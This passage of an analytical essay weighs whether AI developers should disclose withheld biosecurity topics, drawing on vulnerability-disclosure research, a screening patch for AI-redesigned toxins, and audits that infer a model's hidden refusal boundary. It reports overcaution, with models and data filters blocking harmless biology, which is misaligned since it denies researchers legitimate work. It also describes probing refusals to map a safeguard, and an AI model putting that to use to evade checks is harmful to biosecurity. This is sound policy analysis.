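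If naming a method causes deaths, persuading journalists to leave it out should prevent some. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) examined reporting and suicides after 11 countries or regions introduced guidelines for journalists. Reports became 1.33 times as likely to follow the advice not to describe the method. But only three studies counted suicides. Their combined estimate was a 3% fall, with a confidence interval from a 16% fall to an 11% rise, which is too imprecise to show whether withholding the information prevented suicides. The largest fall was in Austria, and it was clearest in regions where the people behind the guidelines worked closely with the media.

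The guidelines are a public rule about hazardous information. Their instruction to journalists to leave out the method doesn't have to list any methods, just as a developer can publish a broad category without listing its topics. But journalists already know which detail the instruction refers to, while a biologist reading a broad category often doesn't know which topics it covers.

In the early 2020s, videos on social media showed how to steal certain Hyundai and Kia cars that lacked a common anti-theft device, and American insurers saw theft claims for the two makes rise several times over. Other makes are the natural comparison, but the vulnerable cars were already easier to steal, and thieves could also learn the method from friends, so the claims don't show how many thefts the videos caused. Because the videos shared a working method, the thefts are also better evidence about publishing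 a protocol than about naming a topic.

### What carries over to biological attacks

The 12% from the library study and the 30% from the suicide studies should not be applied to biological attacks. Anyone can borrow a book or install a VPN in a few minutes, but a person who becomes curious about a biological weapon would still have to do the practical work that most of the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues failed at.

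Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 people a year seriously consider a biological attack and one in 500 of them would succeed, for an average of one successful attack every ten years. If a published list drew in 12% more people who were equally capable, there would be one additional attack about every 83 years. If the list instead attracted nobody new but helped the original 50 choose projects that were twice as likely to work, there would be one additional attack every ten years. The effect on choice could therefore matter much more than the effect on interest. The library study mostly measured interest. The suicide studies come closer to measuring choice, but they can't separate people who changed their method from people who would not otherwise have died.

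Biological attacks are also too rare to study in the same way as library loans. Researchers would need more than 1,000 attacks in each of two periods to reliably detect a 12% rise from one to the next.

A null result is also less reassuring here than it would be for books, because biosecurity experts worry about the one capable reader who might act, not the average effect that publishers care about. If a list changes that person's plans and leaves 100,000 other readers unmoved, the average effect will be close to zero.

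Naming something had the largest effect when it was unfamiliar and the news was widely shared, and no measurable effect for most of the banned books. This pattern probably does carry over to a developer's list, so the developer could use it as a rough guide to which parts need the most caution. An obscure topic likely to interest journalists deserves much more caution than a pathogen that has been on the official lists for decades.

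### An experiment with a harmless task

No one appears to have published an experiment that measures signposting directly, but researchers could run one without any hazardous biology.

One version would be a computer game about a fictional farm. Players must pick one of 200 invented projects to increase the harvest, then write a plan for it. Four of the projects are far better than the rest. An AI assistant in the game helps with most projects but refuses to discuss ten, including the best four. Players can still read about those ten in the game's library, but they only have time to examine 20 projects in total.

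The researchers would assign players at random to groups that read different descriptions of what the assistant withholds. The last column of the table gives the chance that a player would come across at least one of the four best projects, assuming that players with a list search only within it and otherwise pick projects to examine at random.

| Group | What players read | Chance of finding one of the best four |
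|---|---|---|
| No list | Nothing about the withheld projects | 35% |
| Category list | Broad categories that cover 100 projects, including the best four | 60% |
| Padded list | The names of the ten withheld projects, mixed with 30 ordinary ones | 95% |
| Detailed list | The names of the ten withheld projects | 100% |

The padded list is nearly as helpful as the detailed one, because a player with time to examine 20 projects can get through half of it. Adding harmless entries would protect a real list only if it made the list much longer than an attacker has time to examine. The category list reveals less but still helps the player.

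Real players would do worse than these figures, because some wouldn't trust the list and others would fail to recognise an excellent project when they saw it. Comparing their choices with the table would show how much of a list's theoretical value people actually use. Researchers could also compare trained biologists with novices, if the game rewarded the kind of judgement that scientific training gives.

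The score would be the harvest a project could produce, multiplied by the chance that the player's plan would work. Players who chose an ambitious project they couldn't complete would therefore score badly, just as an attacker might fail after reading a list of the most frightening topics. The researchers should also record the questions players ask the assistant. Any extra help that players with a detailed list got by asking about things just outside it would measure how much precise wording shows people where a restriction ends.

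About 60 players in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 35% versus 60%. Detecting an effect as small as the one in the library study, which would raise 35% to about 39%, would take roughly 2,000 players in each group.

Putting the list on every player's screen would exaggerate its effect, because the people Chen and Yang studied mostly ignored what they were free to read. In another version, players would see only a link to the list, and the researchers would count how many opened it.

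The experiment couldn't produce an estimate of real risk. Volunteers playing for a few hours have no wish to hurt anyone and no fear of arrest, and they don't have to find a laboratory. The designers would also put all four of the best projects on the list, whereas a real developer's experts might miss the most dangerous topics or list many that don't matter. And a game can't show how many would-be attackers exist or how many of them would read a developer's documentation.

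Comparisons between the groups would be more trustworthy than the scores. If the category list helped players choose little better than having no list, but the detailed list helped a lot, a developer would have some reason to publish its categories and keep the topics private. If even the detailed list made little difference, the signposting argument would look weaker, at least for people without special training.

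## What software vulnerability disclosure shows

Software security has more experience with publishing information that attackers want than any other field. The people in its studies are trying to do harm, unlike library borrowers or players in a farming game, and they strike often enough for researchers to count the attacks. Specialists have argued for decades about whether to publish weaknesses or keep them secret.

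### Three ways to handle a flaw

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something its makers didn't intend, such as take control of a computer. The vendor, the company that makes the program, fixes the mistake by issuing a patch, which protects users once they install it. Anyone who discovers a vulnerability has three main choices.

Under full disclosure, whoever finds a flaw publishes its details immediately, whether or not a patch exists. In the early 2000s people often did this on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes including working code that exploited the flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and gives it time to prepare a patch. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, receives these reports and later issues public advisories with links to patches.

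Under non-disclosure, the finder either tells nobody or sells the flaw to a buyer who wants it kept secret. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) puts the market price of a new flaw at $5,000 to $500,000. Buyers sometimes pay in instalments that stop if a patch appears.

Disclosure deadlines arose because a vendor that hears about a flaw privately has little reason to fix it quickly. Repairs cost money, and customers don't know about the flaw. CERT/CC therefore normally publishes after 45 days, and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. If the vendor misses the deadline, the finder can publish the flaw even if there is no patch.

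Supporters of full disclosure say that only publicity makes vendors act. They also point out that users who know about a flaw can protect themselves, for instance by turning off the affected feature. They accept that attacks will rise and, according to Bilge and Dumitras, count on the rise to give vendors a reason to issue a patch.

### Swire's model

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire tried to work out when disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. He started from an apparent contradiction between computer experts, who say there is no security through obscurity, and soldiers, who say that loose lips sink ships. Both can be right, because whether disclosure improves security depends on how much it helps each side.

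| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: publish | Public domain: publishing makes little difference |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: tell selected people | Military: keep it secret |

Attackers would find most flaws in open-source software even without disclosure, and many programmers can read the code and repair it. Disclosure does more harm in the military case, because an enemy who learns where the mines are can walk around them, and outsiders won't help improve the minefield.

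Swire also argued that a hidden defence works best against the first attack. It loses value as attackers make more attempts, learn more from each one and share what they learn, unless defenders can keep changing it. Someone attacking a program can often test thousands of variations on a private copy, so secrecy about its defences doesn't last long. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) highlights his contrasting example of surveillance, where secrecy helps the eavesdropper a great deal.

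This part of the model has different implications for AI and biology. An attempt to make a biological weapon is slow, expensive and hard to repeat, so an attacker learns little by trial and error, and secrecy about which projects are promising could stay valuable for years. Asking a chatbot questions is quick and cheap, so secrecy about exactly what its safeguard blocks should lose its value much sooner.

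Aitel (2004), who worked in computer security, rejected Swire's claim that there is no logical or necessary difference between computer security and physical security. He argued that people notice when someone steals a chair but may not know that someone has hacked them. A developer that published a list of withheld topics would have the same problem, because it couldn't tell whether an attacker had read the list and changed plans.

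Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected that supporters of disclosure don't want to reveal every detail. This is a fair criticism of any argument that treats disclosure as all or nothing. A developer's broad categories might belong in the public-domain cell of Swire's table, while a ranked list of obscure topics would belong in one of the two bottom cells.

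### How attackers respond to publication

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure*, measured attacks with honeypots. These are decoy computers with no legitimate use, so almost any contact with them is suspicious. They chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attacks on 14 honeypots during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Attackers used only 44 of the flaws.

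The team first compared changes in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on flaws that were still secret. It concluded that publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and that patching an already known flaw removed 0.48.

The table behind these figures appears to contain arithmetic mistakes. Between the third and fourth periods, attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day, but the calculation counts this as a rise. Recalculating from the averages in the same table gives about 0.27 extra attacks a day after publication and almost no effect from patching. Attacks on published flaws also fell, so the 0.27 comes from a steeper early fall in attacks on the secret flaws.

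In a second analysis, which followed each flaw as its status changed, publication added about 0.11 attacks a day and a patch added another 0.17. When Arora and colleagues also allowed for the passage of time, publication led to a burst of attacks that gradually declined, and a patch for an already public flaw cut attacks sharply. Publication raised attacks in all three analyses, but the direction of the patching effect depended on the method. Because so few flaws were attacked, these results are weak evidence about the size of either effect.

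The delay before the first attack may be a more useful result. Attacks began an average of 40 days after publication if there was no patch, but 16 days if a patch came with it. A patch gives attackers information because they can compare the program before and after the repair to see what changed. A developer that adds a topic to its guard could give a similar clue to anyone who had saved the model's earlier answers.

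Bilge and Dumitras used much more data, drawn from 11 million real computers running Symantec's security software. They took flaws that had become public, identified malicious files that exploited them, and checked whether anyone had downloaded those files before the flaw was disclosed. They found 18 zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers use before the public knows about them. Attackers had used these flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and in one case for 30 months.

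After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Depending on the flaw, Symantec recorded between 183 and 85,000 more variants of the malicious files each day. Some variants were probably repackaged versions of the same attack, though Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this explains such a large increase.

The study did not compare these flaws with similar ones that stayed secret, and the factor of 100,000 is the largest increase, not a typical one. Attackers had also already shown that the 18 flaws were useful. Still, chance or better detection is unlikely to explain an increase this large, which is strong evidence that attackers read what defenders publish.

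Counting attacks doesn't show that secrecy would have been better, because it treats the earlier and later attacks as equal. Most of the earlier attacks were narrow, and attackers had used 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 of the computers, but those victims had almost no defence. Many of the later attacks must have failed because users had installed a patch or their security software recognised the file.

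### Whether publicity speeds repairs

The case for disclosure also depends on vendors responding to it. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

The Shape of Code (2016), a software-engineering blog, replotted the team's data from 2001 to 2003 and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up fixes, because the raw curves don't show it. The team's finding could still hold. If people tend to report the most serious flaws privately and vendors fix those first, privately reported flaws will be fixed sooner on average even if publicity speeds up fixes. But the estimated effect of publicity depends on adjusting for such differences, so it is less certain than a direct comparison would be.

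More recent figures suggest that attackers have become faster, though most come from security companies that sell protection. Critical Start's *Understanding and Defending Against Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* counts 48,185 flaws published in 2025, up from 39,962 in 2024. DeepStrike cites Google's count of 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 78 in 2024. Even if all 90 were among the flaws published that year, they would be only about 0.2% of the total.

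Some attackers act soon after a flaw is published. According to Bright Defense's *80+ Zero-Day Exploit Statistics*, 47.7% of the exploited flaws that the company VulnCheck added to its catalogue in 2025 had identifiers from the same year. This measure is crude because the gap could be one day or eleven months. In a more precise example from DeepStrike, a vendor patched a flaw known as Copy Fail in April 2026, and on 1 May, days after someone published an exploit, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its public catalogue of flaws that attackers are using.

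CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities resembles a list of withheld biological topics with the most dangerous ones marked. Anyone can use it to see which flaws are worth attacking. CISA can publish it because attackers are already using those flaws and users need to know which patches to install first. Attackers would learn more from a ranking of biological topics, and most readers could do nothing to protect themselves.

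AI may shorten these times further. A model that reads code well can help an attacker work out what a patch repaired, and can help a vendor find the flaw first. One security executive who endorses Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the time from disclosure to attack, says that AI brings speed and scale to defence but that attackers have it too. That is an opinion, and none of the figures for 2025 separates the effect of AI from other causes.

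Faster flaw-finding would also weaken coordinated disclosure, which relies on nobody else discovering the flaw during the private period. RAND (2017) studied a collection of undisclosed flaws and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of them within a year. A 90-day wait is fairly safe at that rate, but it would be much riskier if AI tools made rediscovery ten times as common.

### Why biology is different

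The comparison is easier to judge if each part of software disclosure has a counterpart. DNA-synthesis screening has features of both software and biology, so the table includes it.

| | Software | DNA screening | Hazards on a withheld-topics list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | A mistake in a program | The software misses some dangerous orders | A weakness in people, animals or crops |
| Vendor | The company that made the program | DNA companies and makers of screening software | None |
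| Patch | An update | An update | A vaccine, drug or better monitoring, if one is possible |
| Deadline | Often 45 or 90 days | No standard limit | None that anyone could be sure of meeting |
| Defender | Users who install the update | DNA companies that install the update | Health agencies, drug developers and governments |

The last column has no vendor that publicity could pressure into releasing a fix. Publicity may encourage research, as the mousepox paper encouraged work on smallpox drugs, but no company can change the human immune system with an update. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which researchers developed exceptionally quickly, took most of a year to reach the public, and many people waited much longer.

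The model that Arora and colleagues used makes the problem clearer. An attacker who launches k attacks at random can expect

k × n × (1 − θ)

successes, where n is the share of computers that have the flaw and θ is the share whose owners have patched it. Publication raises the number of attackers who know about the flaw. A patch raises θ, which can climb towards 1 within weeks if users are careful. For a biological weakness, θ might stay near zero for years.

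Suppose a secret software flaw attracts five attacks a day and would stay unpatched for 300 days, for a total of 1,500 attacks. If publication raises this to 50 a day but everyone installs a patch within 20 days, the total falls to 1,000, so publication is better. But if the repair takes ten years whether or not anyone publishes, publication means ten times as many attacks on unprotected people. These numbers are invented, and real biological attacks are far rarer. Disclosure reduces harm only if it shortens the period of exposure by a larger factor than it increases the rate of attacks.

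A list of withheld topics also reveals a different kind of information from exploit details. Attackers can use exploit details to get past a defence, but a guard can keep blocking a topic after everyone knows it is blocked. Most of the danger in publishing the list comes from what attackers can learn from it about biology, so the slogan about security through obscurity is not a good argument for publishing it.

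The software practices fit much better when the flaw is in the boundary itself. If a guard blocks school biology or lets a dangerous request through, the AI developer is the vendor and may be able to correct its rules in days. People can report overblocking in public, since this rarely helps an attacker. Someone who finds a gap in the guard should report it privately and give the developer a deadline to fix it. The developer doesn't have to publish the full list for either kind of report, but outsiders who can't read it will find only the mistakes they happen to run into.

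### A confidential repair to DNA screening

Biologists have already borrowed coordinated disclosure from software security for a flaw that had a patch. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether AI protein-design tools could alter known toxins so that DNA companies' screening software would miss them. In their computer tests, most of the altered versions got through.

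The two were preparing the work for a workshop in October 2023. According to The Tech (2025), the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council came with their paper in hand and told them they probably shouldn't distribute it.

Horvitz then consulted Microsoft's security staff, who suggested handling the discovery like a zero-day in software. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* says the analogy is imperfect, because the team was looking for a weakness before anyone exploited it rather than responding to an attack. The team spent ten months working in confidence with DNA companies, makers of screening software and biosecurity organisations. It had to decide whom it could safely tell, and saw little point in excluding people skilled enough to repeat the experiment in a few hours.

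*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports that existing screening tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. After the team developed patches, the tools did much better, especially on the sequences most likely to keep the original protein's function. They caught about 97% of those.

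The whole study took place on computers, which kept the work safe. It shows that screening software missed certain designs, but not that any of the proteins would have been toxic if someone had made them, so the size of the original danger remains uncertain.

The team made the work public only after the repair. It posted an early version, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, in December 2024, and the *Science* paper followed in October 2025. The researchers who reported botulinum toxin H had published their finding before a remedy was available.

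In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz describes a meeting of government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts who still disagreed about publishing. Some wanted full transparency so that other researchers could reproduce the work, while others urged restraint. The team settled on a form of tiered access, in which different readers see different amounts of the information.

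Anyone can read the paper. A scientist who wants the more sensitive data or code must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, and give a name, an employer and a purpose. An expert committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality clause. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, and says it knows of no earlier case in which a leading journal formally endorsed this approach to an information hazard.

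The project had advantages that many biological problems lack. The companies that needed the patch were easy to identify, and they wanted one. The team had to rely on their goodwill because it had no credible threat against a company that refused. A deadline works in software because the finder is willing to publish the vulnerability if the company misses it. A biosecurity researcher who published a dangerous method to punish a slow company might do more harm than the company had.

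The patch also protects only orders that someone screens with it. Microsoft says that companies around the world have adopted it, but a customer could still look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders at all. In June 2026 Microsoft called for further action in *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI*, and Digital Watch's *Microsoft urges stronger biosecurity safeguards as AI transforms biotechnology* reports that the company wants stronger screening requirements, with checks on compliance and enforcement. Even the people who organised the voluntary repair evidently didn't think it was enough.

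More weaknesses are likely to appear. In Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, Horvitz says people could misuse AI to engineer biology in several ways, including some that don't involve proteins. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thinks predicting the dangerous proteins people might create will be a significant challenge.

The agreement allows IBBIS to declassify material when the risk subsides. An AI developer could likewise publish a withheld topic once a good countermeasure is in wide use. For DNA screening, the team published about 14 months after the workshop, but a developer might never be able to publish some of the topics on its list.

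## How far a secret boundary can be inferred

A developer can restrict who reads its list of withheld topics, as IBBIS restricts the DNA-screening data, but it can't stop users from seeing which questions the model answers. Each answer or refusal reveals a little about where the boundary is. Keeping the list secret therefore protects only the part of the boundary that people can't work out by using the model.

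### What a refusal reveals

The bank with the secret limit on card payments has only one number to hide, so a customer can get close to it after a few declined payments. The bank can make this harder by letting the limit depend on the country, the shop and the customer's recent spending. A payment may then fail for any of these reasons, and the customer can't tell which.

Refusals by a chatbot are similar. If users see only whether the model answered, each question gives them at most one bit. The earlier list of 40 topics chosen from 500 contained about 197 bits, so someone who already had the 500 candidates would need at least 197 questions on average to reconstruct it, even if the guard never made a mistake. If the guard made random mistakes on one question in ten, the minimum would rise to about 370. That might deter a casual user, but not a determined one. A refusal that names the rule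 behind it could reveal more than one bit.

Real guards make systematic mistakes. A guard that wrongly blocks a harmless question today will probably block it again tomorrow, so repeating the question doesn't help reveal the mistake. Users can learn how the guard behaves, which may differ from what its developer intended. That is enough for someone who wants to know which questions the model will still answer, but refusals are poor evidence of what the developer's experts fear.

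Suppose a secret list contains 20 of the 1,000 topics in some field, and the guard blocks 18 of the 20. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of the other 980 topics, about 65% of the topics it blocks are on the list. If it wrongly blocks 10% of them, that share falls to about 16%. Reducing wrongful blocks therefore makes each refusal stronger evidence that a topic is on the list, so a developer that wants to stop blocking legitimate questions will find it harder to keep its list secret.

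Current guards are often very inaccurate. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, many of the 16 set-ups refused routine biology at least as often as they refused concealed hazards, so a refusal from one of those set-ups is almost no evidence of danger.

Refusals also depend on things other than the topic. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of how chatbots discuss political figures, found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often when users wrote in Russian. In some of the refusals in the study, the model said it didn't know who the person was. A biologist could also have trouble telling whether a model is following a rule or doesn't know the answer, especially if the developer had filtered the training data.

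The boundary may also move while someone is studying it. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that over three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of risky biology requests rose by almost 30%, while GPT-5.5 Pro's and Grok 4.20's fell and Claude Opus 4.8's barely changed.

### Why broad categories are easier to recover

A user can identify a broad category of questions that a chatbot often refuses without knowing whether any particular refusal was correct. If the chatbot refuses 80% of questions about medical treatment and 5% of all other questions, a few questions are enough to show the difference.

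The exact line is much harder to find. Close to it, the guard might refuse 55% of the questions on one side and 45% of those on the other. Detecting that difference reliably would take nearly 400 different questions on each side, and a narrow topic may not have that many. Guards also seem to be least reliable near the line. SecureBio found that the harmless questions cautious models refused were most often right next to a dangerous subject.

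Research on political censorship suggests how much of a secret boundary outsiders can recover. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built an automated audit that looks for subjects a model refuses to discuss. They tested it on Tulu 3, a small open model whose published safety training data covered 36 topics, so the right answers were known. The audit found 31 of them according to the abstract, but the paper's breakdown by category adds up to 30, which matches the 83% reported in the results. Simply asking the model to list its forbidden topics recovered 77%.

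The audit found all 16 topics in the categories concerned with harm, such as privacy and misinformation. Most of the six topics it missed were about the style of a conversation, such as a user sharing a dream. The topics it found were broad, so the test doesn't show that anyone could recover the exact line within one of them. The 83% also doesn't account for any subjects that the audit reported wrongly.

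Asking directly worked less well on a version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. It didn't reveal that the model avoided subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, which the audit did find. The audit, done by outsiders, also found political refusals in a model that the American company Perplexity had released as an uncensored version of DeepSeek-R1. Perplexity didn't know about these refusals because it had tested the full model, which didn't refuse these subjects, but was serving customers a compressed version that did. It fixed the problem by April 2025.

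Rager and colleagues can't tell whether a developer intended a refusal or the model picked it up by accident. Their audit also needs a kind of access that most commercial services don't offer. Refusals about illegal activities were similar across the models they studied, but refusals about politics varied widely. Someone who compared several models would therefore mostly learn that they all avoid the obvious subjects.

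### Traces of unlearning

Unlearning leaves a different kind of evidence, because the altered model may reply with nonsense instead of refusing. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) tested whether a simple classifier could tell an unlearned model from the original. They applied two unlearning methods to four open models, targeting the hazardous knowledge covered by the WMDP benchmark.

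In the hardest test, the classifier had only the models' written answers to unrelated general-knowledge questions, and guessing would have been right half the time. With the unlearning method that Li and colleagues had introduced, its accuracy ranged from 54% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. With the other method, which changes a model's answers more drastically, its accuracy was close to 100%. A classifier given the models' internal activity was almost always right with both methods.

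The classifiers didn't always work on models they hadn't been trained on. For Li and colleagues' method, classifiers trained on the internal activity of three of the models were right 75% to 99% of the time on the others. The one trained on a Llama model was right 49% to 58% of the time, little better than guessing.

This shows only that someone has altered a model, which its developer may have announced anyway. The team argues that knowing this could still help an attacker decide which models are worth the effort of restoring. Traces that revealed what the developer had removed would be more worrying. In a further test on an even mixture of questions about removed subjects and other questions, the team could tell the two apart with more than 70% accuracy.

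In practice, far fewer than half the questions would concern removed subjects. If 2% did, and the test was right 70% of the time on both removed and retained subjects, fewer than one in 20 of the questions it flagged would be about a removed subject. The team also knew what had been removed and had the original models for comparison. An outsider studying a commercial model usually has neither advantage. Filtering the training data probably leaves even less evidence to find, because the model never had the knowledge and there may be no earlier version to compare it with.

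### Delisted search results

In one case under European law, outsiders recovered part of a hidden list. In 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled that people could ask search engines to remove certain outdated or irrelevant links from the results for their names, which is often called the right to be forgotten. The web page stays online, and the link still appears in other searches. By May 2016 people had asked Google to remove about 1.5 million links, and it had agreed to remove about 43% of them.

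Google tells a website which of its links it has removed but not who asked. Several British news organisations republished the 283 links they were told about. In *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media*, Xue, Magno and colleagues (2016) identified the 80 people who had requested 103 of the removals. They could not identify anyone for the other 180, probably because most of those articles didn't name the person who had made the request.

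The researchers also looked for removals that nobody had published, and found two among 4,164 articles from the Spanish newspaper *El Mundo*. Nobody outside Google knows how many of those articles it had delisted, so the success rate is unknown. The researchers guessed, but did not test, that someone with more resources could find 30% to 40% of the delisted news links in the European Union. Keith Ross, one of the researchers, said in the Columbia Journalism Review that for online newspapers the law "may not prove very effective at all".

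People can infer what is on the hidden list because Google's rule depends on context. The same article disappears from one search and appears in another, so comparing the two reveals that it is on the list. An AI developer that answers a question for a verified scientist and refuses it for everyone else creates a similar difference, although only people with both kinds of access can see it.

The researchers also had the newspaper's archive, which contained every article that Google might have hidden. Chatbot users can likewise list candidate topics from textbooks and public control lists, but they can't ask about a topic they have never thought of. Refusals are therefore more useful for confirming a suspicion than for finding a new topic. A model's output might still reveal subjects it was trained to refuse, as Tulu 3's did, but it can't reveal information the model lacks, or the rules of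 a separate guard if the model was never exposed to them.

Information that people can recover may still attract little notice. After the British sites republished the links, attention increased for ten of the 22 people whom Xue and colleagues could measure on Google, and for 20 of the 44 on Twitter. The effect might have been larger if the sites had published the names as well as the links.

### Silence in the physics journals

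The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, wanted to keep up with foreign research on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on the subject for two years. In 1942 he concluded from the lack of publications that these countries were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet programme.

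Flyorov was right about the Americans, but silence can have other causes. The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books cites a claim that the lack of any American response to his own discovery also helped convince the Soviets. It then points out that the Soviet pact with Nazi Germany gave Americans a good reason not to reply.

The letter may also have achieved little. In a 1995 review for The New York Review of Books, the physicist Rudolf Peierls wrote that it might not have made a difference by itself, because Soviet spies had obtained a British report saying that a bomb was feasible. The historian David Holloway gives the dates in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The report reached Moscow in October 1941, six months before Flyorov's letter, and nobody acted on it. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942, after other intelligence arrived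 about German work, and made it a crash programme only after the United States bombed Hiroshima.

Flyorov inferred from the journals' silence that a secret project existed. The silence revealed the broad subject, but not useful details such as how to build a bomb. The Soviets learned much of that from spies and their own research, and some from work published before the silence. Holloway says that two Soviet physicists used a paper by Peierls to estimate how much uranium a bomb would need, and that Peierls had wondered whether to publish it.

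Flyorov also needed expertise to notice the silence, because he had to know what physicists ought to have been publishing. A trained virologist might similarly notice that a model can answer questions about everything around a subject but not about the subject itself. A novice would be less likely to see the gap, so people with the most training can infer the most from a hidden boundary.

### What secrecy can still achieve

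These findings weaken the case for hiding broad categories. Users will recover most of them anyway, so a developer gives away little by publishing them. Secrecy can also be harder on honest users than on attackers, because a biologist with a deadline may give up after two refusals, while an attacker may spend weeks finding out what the model will answer.

Opponents of publication still have a good argument for withholding the finer details that would help an attacker most. If the guard uses the same words for every refusal, users can't tell which topics the developer considers most dangerous, or why. They also can't easily discover obscure topics they wouldn't have thought to ask about.

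Secrecy can be worthwhile even when it only makes the boundary slower or harder to discover, because some attackers will lose interest and others will make mistakes. Google limits how quickly one user can search, which would have slowed a larger version of the *El Mundo* experiment. An AI developer can also limit questions and investigate accounts that keep asking about sensitive subjects, but not if people can download the model and question it in private. A delay of a few weeks does little to stop a patient attacker if the biological weakness will last for years.

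A developer could hide the boundary better by blocking more topics, but legitimate users would then lose access to more harmless ones. In the example of 1,000 topics, cutting the share of blocked topics that are really on the list from 65% to 16% means wrongly blocking 98 harmless topics instead of about ten. Some models already refuse many harmless requests. Applied Scientific's *RefusalBench* found refusal rates of 3% to 91% for such requests among nine models that reliably refuse clearly dangerous ones.

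Xue and colleagues considered the same remedy for search results. Google could remove a delisted article from every search, whether or not the search included the person's name. They thought many people would call this "a strong form of censorship". For example, if police arrested two people and a court later cleared one, nobody could find the article about the arrests by searching for the other. Removing the article from every search might not keep the delisting secret either, because anyone who knew the article existed could notice that it never appeared.

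## How unclear boundaries block legitimate biology

Some models already refuse a good deal of harmless biology, and their developers don't seem to be doing it to hide anything. Supporters of publication often blame vague rules, arguing that if nobody has settled exactly where the line is, the people and programs that apply it will err toward blocking too much. Vagueness can have this effect, but only when a developer fears missed hazards more than false alarms. Even then, the developer could fix part of the problem without publishing anything.

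### Why uncertainty moves the line outward

A guard or filter usually estimates the probability, p, that a question or document is hazardous. If letting a hazard through costs M and blocking something harmless costs F, blocking does less damage on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as saying that p is above F / (F + M). A developer that considers a missed hazard 99 times as costly as a false alarm should therefore block anything with more than a 1% chance of being hazardous.

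A threshold this low does little harm if the rule is clear. Suppose a labeller with a clear rule reads 1,000 harmless papers about viruses. The labeller is almost certain that 950 of them are harmless, giving each a 0.1% chance of being hazardous, and gives the other 50 a 5% chance. The filter removes those 50. Now suppose the rule is vague, so the labeller can't rule out a problem with 600 of the papers and gives each of them a 5% chance. The filter removes 600, although the papers and the threshold are the same as before. (These numbers are invented.)

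The same uncertainty that makes a cautious developer block more papers would lead a company that worried more about annoying its customers to block fewer. Its threshold would be above 50%, so all 600 doubtful papers would get through, along with any hazardous papers that the labeller was equally unsure about.

### What a cautious filter removed

The error rates that O'Brien and colleagues published for their filter show how often a cautious filter catches documents it shouldn't. On a test set made from Li and colleagues' papers, the term list caught about 98% of the target documents (its recall), but only 58% of the documents it caught were targets (its precision). When the team added web documents to the test, recall stayed at 98% but precision fell to 44%.

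Precision on ordinary web text was probably lower still. The web documents in the data came from about 75,000 that the term list had flagged, and the language model that labelled them judged that only about 11% contained proxy knowledge. If that sample was typical, about 30 million of the roughly 35 million documents that the strongest filter removed from the main phase of training contained none. This estimate is rough because the language model may have mislabelled many documents. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters' accuracy on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult.

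The amount removed also depended heavily on the threshold. In the main phase of training, the strongest filter, which used the term list alone, removed 8.42% of the documents, while a two-stage version with a classifier cut-off of 0.5 removed 0.94%. Part of that difference comes from adding the classifier. For the last phase, the team ran the same two stages at two cut-offs, which isolates the effect of the cut-off: 0.0105 removed 4.96% of the documents and 0.5 removed 2.02%. If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, choosing 0.0105 would mean treating a missed document as about 94 times as bad as a wrongly deleted one.

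Even with the classifier's review, the filter at the lower cut-off deleted a review article on the possible causes of Crohn's disease, an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the COVID-19 pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. O'Brien and colleagues found that non-technical writing about the pandemic was a common source of such mistakes.

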